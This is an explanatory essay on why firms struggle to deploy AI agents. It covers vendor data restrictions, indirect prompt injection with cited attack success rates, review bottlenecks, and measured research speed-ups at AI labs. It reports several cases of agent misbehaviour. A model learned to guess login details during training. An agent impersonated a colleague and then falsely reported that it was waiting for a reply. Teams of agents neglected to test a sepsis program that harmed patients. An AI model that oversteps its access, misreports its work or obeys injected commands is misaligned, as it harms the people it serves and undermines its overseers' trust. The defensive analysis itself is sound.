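In May 2025 Salesforce, which owns the workplace messaging service Slack, changed Slack's terms to stop search companies such as Glean from copying or indexing messages for the long term, according to Cyprus Mail's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025). McLaughlin and Palazzolo's *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data* first reported that the block applies even when the customer who wrote the messages agrees. Salesforce does offer outside agents a live search tool and an MCP server, so the insurer's agent could look up a Slack message about the haulage firm. But the insurer couldn't have Glean build one permanent index of its Slack messages, emails and contracts.

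SAP's restrictions matter more for invoices, because many large companies keep their orders and accounts in its software. A policy published on 27 April (SAP, 2026) lets autonomous agents connect, and customers extract data in bulk, only through routes that SAP endorses. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) says the policy also covers workarounds through proxies, and warns customers of a steep price rise in 2027. SAP's chief executive said customers don't have to pay for access to their own data, but Techzine's *SAP blocks external AI agents, Salesforce and ServiceNow don't* notes that this spoken assurance isn't a contract.

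SAP justifies the policy on grounds of security and the load that agents put on its systems. In an article it sponsored on VentureBeat, SAP also argues that an agent which follows a sales order through delivery and billing to the ledger takes in both the customer's data and SAP's model of how a business fits together, which the company has refined over five decades. An agent has to follow this same trail to resolve a disputed invoice, so it is hard to protect the model without also obstructing the work.

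SAP has loosened its restrictions on outside agents since the spring. At its conference in May, its chief customer officer told Techzine that the only route for outside agents was to pass their requests to SAP's own assistant, Joule. By the end of June, SAP was also offering an MCP gateway and letting customers run other MCP servers at their own risk, according to ASUG. The gateway for SAP's preferred route still wasn't ready. *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule* (Tredger, 2026) reports that SAP's technology chief said in late October that the company now gave outside agents full interoperability. A customer that waited for the preferred route would have lost about six months, however good its agent was.

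### Instructions hidden in documents

Firms also have a good security reason of their own to restrict agents. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, so it can follow text in a document as if it were an instruction. In an indirect prompt injection attack, somebody hides a command in a document that an agent will read. Anthropic gives the example of an email with a hidden command to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. An agent that handles disputes is especially exposed because it must read messages from people who want money from the firm.

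The possible loss depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Suppose the insurer receives 1,000 hostile emails a year and 1% of them succeed. If the agent can only issue credits of up to $200, the ten successes cost at most $2,000. If it can also change the bank accounts into which the insurer pays claims, and each success then costs $50,000, the total is $500,000. To bring the loss back to $2,000, the success rate would have to fall to 0.004%, or one email in 25,000.

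*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, most of them from 2025. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. In nearly all the scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if it also left no trace in the agent's final reply, so the user would not have noticed it. The attackers could read the agent's conversation before writing their text, which a real attacker usually can't, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

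Newer models are better at resisting attacks from such competitions. In Anthropic's September 2026 tests, attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. Against most other developers' models, attacks succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time with 15 attempts. Fable 5.1 was weakest when it controlled a screen (4.1% with 15 attempts), while no attack worked when it used tools such as those an MCP server provides. This is another reason for the insurer to prefer a connector to screen control when it has the choice.

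Attacks succeeded much more often when Anthropic used an automated attacker that had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios as the test. This attacker succeeded in 57% of attempts against Fable 5.1, or 13% when extra safeguards screened what the model read. Without those safeguards, every successful attack came after a safety filter had passed the request to an older model. Few criminals could practise on the insurer's exact set-up, so the 57% figure is more a stress-test result than a forecast of real attacks, but a firm that judged its agent by the 0.1% figure alone would be overconfident.

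The test closest to office work is PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which plants attacks in tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. The attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra, 10% against Claude Fable 5.2 and 91% against Grok 4.5. PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks and chose them to be effective, so the rates probably overstate everyday risk. Still, the risk doesn't seem negligible even with the best current models.

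Prompt injection is more likely to succeed when attackers can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier test in which one strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time. Some situations must therefore be much harder to exploit than others, so a firm can gain a lot by finding the easily exploited ones before it gives an agent more permissions.

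Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that prompt injection incidents remain limited, even though the security organisation OWASP ranks prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models. This is only mildly reassuring, because firms have mostly kept agents away from their most valuable systems, and Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are now developing tools for these attacks.

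The insurer can reduce the danger by dividing the work. One agent reads the customer's email and fills in a form with an invoice number, an amount and a reason chosen from a list. Another agent, which can issue credits, sees only the form. A command hidden in the email can then do little harm, but the form also leaves little room for an unusual explanation. It also takes time to design the form, set the limits and test both agents.

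### Two weeks to build, twelve months to approve

Grogan-Avignon and Wang's team built an agent application for a large corporation in about two weeks. It took another twelve months to reach production, so AI that wrote the application instantly would have shortened the project by less than 4%. The teams responsible for infrastructure, security, data governance, applications and the company's central AI gateway all had to agree, and at first somebody had to review every change to the test settings by hand.

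This is the speakers' account of one unnamed company, which they presumably picked because it was striking. Broader evidence is weak. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI, but not how long they took to connect it to their systems, and the consultancies that ask about obstacles also sell help with them. In Deloitte's 2025 survey, 38% of organisations were piloting agents and 11% had them in production. Long delays could explain the gap, but so could most of the pilots having only just begun.

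The first project's delays may also overstate how long later ones will be held up. If nine of the twelve months went on things that other agents can reuse, such as credentials, logging and an approved gateway, the next application would take three months. Grogan-Avignon also recommends turning approval steps into code. The insurer might automatically approve any agent that reads only listed fields and can't issue a credit above $200, and hold meetings only for the rest. Wang's team eventually automated the review of its test settings.

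### What better models can overcome

Many people expect sufficiently capable models to work around missing data as a clever new employee does. This is largely right for disorganised data. A model that reads 300 emails in a minute doesn't need them to be filed properly, and Toyota's agent already saves its staff from having to use the mainframe. Contradictory records are harder to handle, but a better model should at least notice the conflict and explain it to the right person.

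Better models should also recover some unrecorded knowledge. If the haulage firm's last six invoices were all exactly 10% below the list price, a good agent would suspect a discount and ask the sales manager. Current agents have plenty of room to improve, since those in Xuan's test missed much of what their simulated colleagues knew. But no model can recover what was said on a phone call that left no trace and nobody remembers.

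Permission is different, because an agent capable enough to get around a barrier makes the problem worse. While training Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some practice environments had accidentally rewarded guessing login details, and that the habit had spread to other environments. It removed the faulty environments from later training. This finding gives a security team reason to restrict a more capable agent more tightly. But progress in resisting hidden instructions could persuade the same team to approve wider access. Even once a model is trustworthy enough, the firm still has to decide whether to grant that access.

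Better models will do less to ease vendor restrictions than to ease the other limits on access. An agent could probably read SAP's screens without using its APIs, but an insurer that relied on this would risk breaching its contract with SAP. More capable agents also make access more valuable, which gives vendors a reason to charge more for it. In the longer run, agents might weaken vendors' position by making it cheaper to switch to a rival's software, though switching takes a large company a long time.

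An agent needs all the pieces to resolve a dispute, so these differences limit how much a better model can help. Suppose the contract, the email, the order history and permission to issue a credit are each available in 80% of disputes, independently. The agent then has everything it needs in 41% of disputes. If a better model could always find the contract and the email, that figure would rise to 64%. To raise it further, the insurer would need approvals from its own security team and better terms from its software vendor.

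## Checking AI work and answering for its mistakes

An agent with every record and permission it needs can still get a refund wrong, and the risk grows with the length of the job. If a single error ruins the result, the calculation is the same as for the 20 figures in the insurer's quarterly memo. At 95% accuracy per step, all 20 steps succeed 36% of the time, and at 99% they succeed 82% of the time. Unlike the memo's figures, though, the steps happen in sequence, so an early error can spoil later steps, but the agent also has time to notice the error.

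### Catching errors along the way

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this sum around to ask how many steps an agent can complete with a given probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Here p is the chance of success at each step. If s is 50%, an agent can complete about 13 steps when p is 95%, 69 when p is 99%, and 693 when p is 99.9%. An improvement that looks tiny on a single-step test can therefore make much longer jobs possible.

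The formula assumes that p stays constant and that the agent never corrects itself. To test the first assumption, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Models that answered without reasoning first became less accurate once the conversation contained their own mistakes, and making the models larger didn't help. Models that reasoned first didn't have this problem. GPT-5, now an old model, could add more than 2,100 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy.

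Self-correction matters more for current agents. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and repairs a share c of its errors in time, the chance that a step does lasting damage falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c). An agent that is right 95% of the time and repairs 80% of its errors does as well as one that is right 99% of the time and repairs none. It completes 20 steps 82% of the time, compared with 44% if it repairs only 19% of its errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) measured a repair rate of about 19% for a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on tests of multi-step tool use. The best models presumably do better, but it's hard to say by how much.

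Agents often fail to act on evidence of an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to analyse 95 failed runs of older multi-agent systems. The error that caused the failure typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. Every run in the sample failed, so the study can't show how often agents notice a mistake and recover.

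Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

Models correct their own mistakes more dependably when they get outside feedback. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that without such feedback, models don't reliably improve their reasoning by rechecking it. A failed test gives an agent this feedback, which is another advantage of checkable work.

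*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) took a different approach, splitting the task into very small steps and correcting errors at each one. In a simple version of this, taking the majority answer from three independent attempts raises the chance of getting a step right from 95% to 99.3%, and the chance of completing 20 steps from 36% to 86%. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Somebody must also first divide the job into steps that each have one right answer, which is easy for a sum but hard for a billing dispute.

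### When handing over a task pays

An employer can tolerate a lot of errors if they are cheap to find and fix. Handing over a task pays when

run + review + (1 − a) × redo + u × damage < person

Here *a* is the acceptance rate, the share of the agent's outputs that a reviewer would accept without rework, and *u* is the chance that a serious error gets past the reviewer. The other terms are costs. "Redo" is the cost of redoing the task after a rejection, and "person" is the cost of giving the task to a person instead of the agent.

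One of the insurer's engineers could write a small feature for $800. An agent's run costs $40 and the review costs $150. If the reviewer rejects the result, an engineer writes the feature from scratch for $800. Leaving out unnoticed errors for now, delegation costs an average of $190 + $800 × (1 − a), where a is the acceptance rate. That is less than $800 whenever the acceptance rate is above about 24%. An agent that fails three times out of four still saves a little money, because each failed attempt wastes only $190.

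| Case | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| An engineer writes it | $800 |
| Agent, 15.8% accepted (Fable 5's rate on freelance projects) | $864 |
| Agent, 50% accepted | $590 |
| Agent, 50% accepted, 1% chance of an unnoticed $50,000 error | $1,090 |
| Agent, 90% accepted, same chance of an unnoticed error | $770 |

A 1% chance of an unnoticed $50,000 error adds $500 in expected cost, enough that an agent with a 50% acceptance rate is no longer worth using. The agent would then need an acceptance rate above 86%.

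The example understates the case for delegation in two ways. First, engineers also make serious mistakes, so only the agent's extra risk should count against it. If an engineer working alone made the same $50,000 error 1% of the time, the engineer's real cost would be $1,300, and delegation would again be the cheaper option. Second, a rejected draft may be worth keeping. If an engineer could repair it for $300, delegation would cost at most $490 before counting unnoticed errors, no matter how few drafts were accepted.

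The same rule can show how much to spend on review. Cutting the cost of a review from $150 to $50 saves $100, but the firm loses money overall if the cut raises the chance of the $50,000 error by more than 0.2 percentage points. The rule assumes that a firm can always buy more of reviewers' time at the same price, which is often false.

### What maintainers would merge

Test scores are a poor guide to how often maintainers accept AI-written changes. In a March 2026 study, METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes go into an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written changes to three projects. Most of the changes had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people had screened for faulty tasks. The maintainers would have merged only about half of those that passed. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, while others broke other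 code or didn't fix the problem.

METR adjusted that figure for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. It mixed human-written changes that the projects had already merged into the set for review, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those. The gap also affects time horizons: Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon was about 50 minutes when METR judged success by the tests, but about eight minutes when it used the maintainers' decisions.

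The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, couldn't revise their work after a reviewer's comments, so METR doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on what agents can do. The result still matters for the delegation rule. If an agent passes the tests 60% of the time and maintainers accept half of what passes, the acceptance rate is 30%, barely above the break-even point in the example.

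Newer models also struggle to meet this standard on hard tasks. According to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), the best model in June, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest part of a test of whether maintainers would merge a change. The tasks are different, so the score doesn't mean that models have got worse. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) concludes from a manual inspection of 717 pull requests that some rejections are not the agent's fault.

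### The queue for review

Suppose only two engineers may approve changes to an insurer's billing code, and together they can review 10 a day. If AI agents raise the number of changes submitted from 8 a day to 12, the queue grows by 2 every day. After 60 working days, 120 changes are waiting, and a new one waits 12 working days for review.

At Meta, the number of changes per developer rose 51% over a year and the amount of code in each roughly doubled, according to *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026). Each developer was therefore producing about three times as much code to review. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and some large groups have thousands waiting for review.

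The broadest data come from the latest paper by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026). *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents* (Cross, 2026) reports that review time rose 49% at firms that used coding agents, while the amount of code rose by up to 30%. Reviewers also asked for changes nearly twice as often as before.

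An earlier version of the paper found that the average pull request had not grown, so the extra requests probably reflect worse drafts rather than just bigger ones. Another possible cause is that some firms tightened their approval rules after outages, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026).

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) shows worse results. Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, followed 22,000 developers for two years and compared each team's periods of low and high AI use. When use was high, the median time in review rose 441%, teams merged 31% more changes without any review, bugs per developer rose 54%, and incidents per merged change more than tripled.

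The last figure, a tripling, is hard to reconcile with two others from Faros. Monthly incidents rose 58% and merged changes per developer rose 16%, which would imply only about a third more incidents per change. The averages may cover different teams, but the tripling is still somewhat doubtful.

Some evidence points the other way. Danjou (2026), who runs the software company Mergify, analysed more than 200,000 merges and found that AI-assisted changes broke the main version of the code 1.9% of the time, compared with 4.4% for other changes. But Mergify's customers already test changes carefully before merging them, and automatic tests catch this kind of fault. AI could therefore reduce obvious faults while adding subtle ones that surface later.

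The evidence that code review has become slower is better than the evidence that software has become worse. In a survey described by Kerner (2026) in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 45% of engineers and engineering leaders named code review as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, though the survey's sponsor sells AI code review.

### Agents that check less in teams

AI agents can check their work less when they share a job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's models write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but the data made it impossible to do both. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among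 eight coding agents.

Teams of agents running Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than single agents running the same model. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less for two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. Employers therefore can't assume that a better model will make a safer team, or that a team that behaves well on one task will behave well on another.

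The transcripts suggest a reason. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished sepsis program on real data, to notice that it harmed patients, or to try to fix it when they noticed. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a group often fail to help. Each agent kept to its assigned part, which is usually what an employer wants, but none took responsibility for the whole program.

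The two goals conflicted by design, so the teams' programs missed more patients but cost less to run. This shows a change in priorities more than a loss of skill. The link between diffusion of responsibility and the results was also much weaker for the news recommender.

Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification combined with one agent responsible for the whole program and able to change any file. At the insurer, that agent would run complete bills through the new tax module and could fix a fault in any part, whoever wrote it.

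### Remedies and where they fail

Some people think more review is the wrong answer. Laycock (2026) suggests in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* that firms have been using code review to solve the wrong problems, and Faros recommends improving the code before it reaches a reviewer. Firms have several ways to rely less on human reviewers.

The most obvious option is automated review. In the survey Kerner describes, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. An AI reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the other reviewers. If an engineer misses 10% of serious faults and an AI reviewer independently misses 20%, both will miss only 2% of them. If the AI reviewer overlooks everything the engineer overlooks, the figure stays at 10%. An agent reviewing code written by its own model may well repeat the assumption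 that caused the fault.

A test that passes without the fix doesn't show that the fix works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' merged fixes for slow software. In 17 of 28 fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old code. Nine of 30 fixes brought no significant improvement or made the software slower, even though maintainers had approved them. For a bug fix, a simple precaution is to check that the new test fails on the old code. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that a test written for one particular change may reject other correct solutions.

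A staged rollout, in which a firm releases a change to a few customers first, limits the damage from errors that show up quickly. Suppose the insurer starts with 10% of its customers and catches 80% of serious errors at that stage, when they have cost $5,000 instead of $50,000. The expected loss from a 1% chance of error falls from $500 to $140, and the total at 50% acceptance falls to $730, so delegation saves money again.

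Rare and delayed errors are harder to catch this way. If a fault affects one bill in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 bills has less than a 10% chance of including one. The insurer would need to test about 30,000 bills for a 95% chance. A mistake in an annual levy won't appear until the levy is due, no matter how many bills the insurer checks before then.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent undo a mistake by saving matching copies of its working notes and its environment, so that it can return to an earlier point and try again with what it has learned. This improved success rates on long engineering tasks. But Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In most of the others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

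An agent cannot take back an email or a payment once it has left the firm. Returning the agent to an earlier step can even cause a second payment. A unique reference for each payment should block duplicates, but if the software derives it from the wording of the agent's request, it may not match, because the agent writes the request afresh each time. The reference should come from the invoice.

### Why a person's name stays on the work

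Firms usually keep a named person responsible for work that AI agents do, partly because a court or regulator needs somebody to hold to account. CIO Dive quotes a partner at the consultancy Bain as saying that people and organisations are responsible for the decisions their agents make.

A firm would have good reasons to name a responsible person even if the law didn't require it. An engineer who will have to explain a wrong tax rate to 50,000 customers has a strong incentive to run one more test. The firm also needs someone with the authority to stop a release and the standing to refuse a sales manager who wants it out by Friday. Agents can do some of this job, as the safety lead in the sepsis experiment did. But an agent has no salary or professional licence to lose, and it can't compensate a customer.

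Naming someone to answer for AI work achieves little if that person has no time to check it. A manager who must approve 60 changes in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, and will probably approve most of them on trust. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found that 44% of 230 merged agent changes from May and June 2026 had no human reviewer. Relying on one careful person causes delays instead. An engineer interviewed for Chen and Stratton's paper depended on a single senior colleague, who could look at the changes only about once a week.

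Microsoft argues that firms should therefore decide which work a person must approve and which can go ahead without human review. The insurer might let agents reword its help pages if the changes pass an automatic check, but require a named engineer to approve anything that affects a bill. If each approval takes 45 minutes, one engineer can answer for about ten changes a day, no matter how many agents are writing them.

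## What AI companies and other firms have gained so far

AI companies are better placed than other employers to get work out of agents. They have the newest models, including some they haven't released, their staff want to use them, and they control most of the code and data an agent needs. Much of their work can also be checked. For example, they can measure whether a change to a training program makes it faster. Agents seem to have sped up research at OpenAI and Anthropic, but by much less than one would expect from the amount of agent activity.

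### Agents at OpenAI

The typical OpenAI researcher spent almost nothing on agents in February 2026. Willison describes a company chart in which median daily spending rose to about $50 by April, $150 by June and $600 by late August. OpenAI says one researcher in ten used more than $7,000 a day. It values usage at the prices it charges outside customers. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the top researchers' bills at up to $23,000 a day.

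Until June, the agents' total running time was less than the research staff's total working time. By mid-August, it was 3.1 times as long, including the running time of helpers that agents start themselves, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

OpenAI has also estimated how often agents finish a research task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

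| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates may be too high for research as a whole. For similar figures in September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with unclear outcomes, which are probably harder to check than the rest.

Fitting METR's logistic curve to the rates, using the midpoint of each band, gives rough time horizons. The 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, and the 16-minute figure matches the internal OpenAI horizon that Naam compared with METR's chart. These estimates are uncertain because each curve rests on only two points and the 80% figures lie far below the shortest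 tasks in the data. But if they are roughly right, agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones, and dependability on short tasks would matter more to an employer who wants to stop checking the work.

Success also depends heavily on the task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Monitoring mostly means reading logs and noticing problems, while code that runs models for users has to be correct and fast across many machines, which may explain part of the difference.

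OpenAI sorted its researchers' agent use into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Use grew in all six between January and August, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents produced. Over the six months before the September report, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

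Agents now do much of the troubleshooting when researchers' experiments break, an easily missed gain that saves time for both the researchers and the colleagues who used to help them. Teams that held office hours for these problems saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them.

### Why more activity isn't equal progress

Agents' running time includes time spent on dead ends, and OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind such measures because the work that agents can't do becomes the bottleneck. Researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since January 2025, but they also had much more computing power.

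An episode from the same month shows that total activity can hide large shifts between models. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, in the training workloads OpenAI analysed, the computing power that researchers allocated to Astra-class models, the company's most advanced, fell by 59%. Researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, so the total stayed almost the same.

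The amount of code has the same weakness. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) has a formula for converting faster coding into a researcher's overall speed-up, U:

U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here β is the share of time that went to coding before AI, g is the factor by which coding has sped up, and σ measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as designing experiments. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes U = g^β, and the amount of code grows by a factor of g. If coding used to take a third of a researcher's time and the researcher now produces eight times as much code, the overall speed-up is 8^(1/3), or 2.

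| Increase in useful code | Coding was a third of the job | Coding was half of the job |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 4 times | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 8 times | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The choice of σ makes little difference here. With coding at a third of the job and eight times the code, the speed-up is 1.9 if σ is 0.5 and 2.0 if σ is 2. How much of the extra code was worth writing matters much more. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa concludes from the eightfold figure that coding agents alone plausibly make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, which is reasonable if most of the extra code is useful. If only half of it is, the speed-up is 1.6 for someone who used to spend a third of their time coding.

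### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR was able to look beyond these measures of activity during eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with a team equal to about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

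METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite unsure of this figure and wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of AI capability, which combines many tests into one score. That score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

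Other reasonable ways to analyse the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and argues that someone who looked only at public models could have missed the acceleration.

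Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic's reason, keeping confidential information from other developers, is plausible, but readers have to take METR's word for how much of the acceleration comes from AI, which METR tentatively puts at about 80%. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

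Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of progress due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that catastrophic risk from them was low.

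The factor of two describes how fast the models improve, not how much faster each researcher works. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. Capability grows through more training compute and better methods. If each used to supply half of the growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. If methods used to supply two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

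Better methods require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that AI adds only labour. The labour needed then grows with the square of the speed-up, so improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. This requirement rises further as researchers use up the easier ideas, perhaps to about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

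That agreement is weaker support than it seems. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and judged a staff survey to be weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people find it hard to judge their own speed-up. Ten is also far above the figure of about two that Kwa inferred from the amount of code. AI may now speed up many tasks besides coding, and the models have improved since the spring. Alternatively, labour may matter more than Cotra assumes. If its weight were 70% instead of 50%, making methods improve 2.5 times as fast would take 3.7 times the labour instead of 6.25. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right.

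### Controlled trials

A cleaner way to measure a speed-up is to randomly choose which tasks people can use AI for. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. Developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The result was surprising and useful at the time, but it describes the tools of early 2025.

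METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, working on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include zero.

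The larger problem was that developers had come to depend on AI too much for the trial to work. Some refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without it, and lower pay probably added to the refusals. Between 30% and 50% of participants kept some tasks out of the trial. One developer avoided submitting issues that would take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI.

Suppose a developer has two tasks like that, plus eight that each take five hours by hand and four and a half with AI. AI halves the total time, from 80 hours to 40. If the developer keeps the two large tasks out of the trial, it will measure a saving of only 10%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. It also had trouble timing people who worked on something else while their agents ran.

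The newest trial avoids the first problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model). METR randomly assigned each participant to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

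This is a large gain from changing models within a year. But it compares one model with another, so it can't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. Multiplying the 1.8 by the savings from the earlier trial would also be a mistake, because that trial involved different people and tasks. The pilot used only one task, and a timer can measure success on it. Reaching a given result in nearly half the time also doesn't make the final result nearly twice as good, since improvements to a script usually get harder to find as the day goes on.

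Faster work may also be worth less than the time saved suggests. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) asked separately how much less time tasks take and how valuable a worker's team or leadership would find the work. Speed and value can diverge when people take on work because AI makes it easy. For example, an engineer at the insurer might build a dashboard in an afternoon instead of a week, which counts as a large speed-up even if nobody uses it. Some developers in METR's second trial did switch to kinds of task that suited AI.

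### Gains elsewhere

Outside the AI companies, many more firms use AI than have seen results from it. Most executives that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported no effect on productivity or employment.

Those answers are consistent with a real gain. Suppose the insurer has 2,000 employees, including 60 programmers who spend 40% of their time coding. If agents halve the coding time, the firm saves the equivalent of 12 full-time jobs, or 0.6% of its labour. If 800 office staff also save half an hour of each eight-hour day on letters and memos, the firm saves the equivalent of another 50 jobs, bringing the total to 3.1% of its labour.

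Even this estimate assumes that people use all the saved time well. If they use half of it well, the gain is about 1.6%, close to the 1.4% that the executives expected over the next three years. An executive could easily miss a gain of that size at a firm whose sales can move by 10% in an ordinary year. The same tools have a much larger effect on an AI company as a whole, because a far larger share of its staff does the work that agents speed up most.

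The example also suggests why employment changes slowly. The insurer has saved 62 jobs' worth of time, but in small pieces spread across 860 people, and no job has disappeared. Managers would have to reorganise the work before they could employ fewer people, and they might prefer to answer customers faster or clear a backlog. Stable employment is therefore weak evidence about what AI can do. Cotra even assumes in her calculation that Anthropic's human workforce keeps growing at roughly its old rate.

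### What the gap says about the limits

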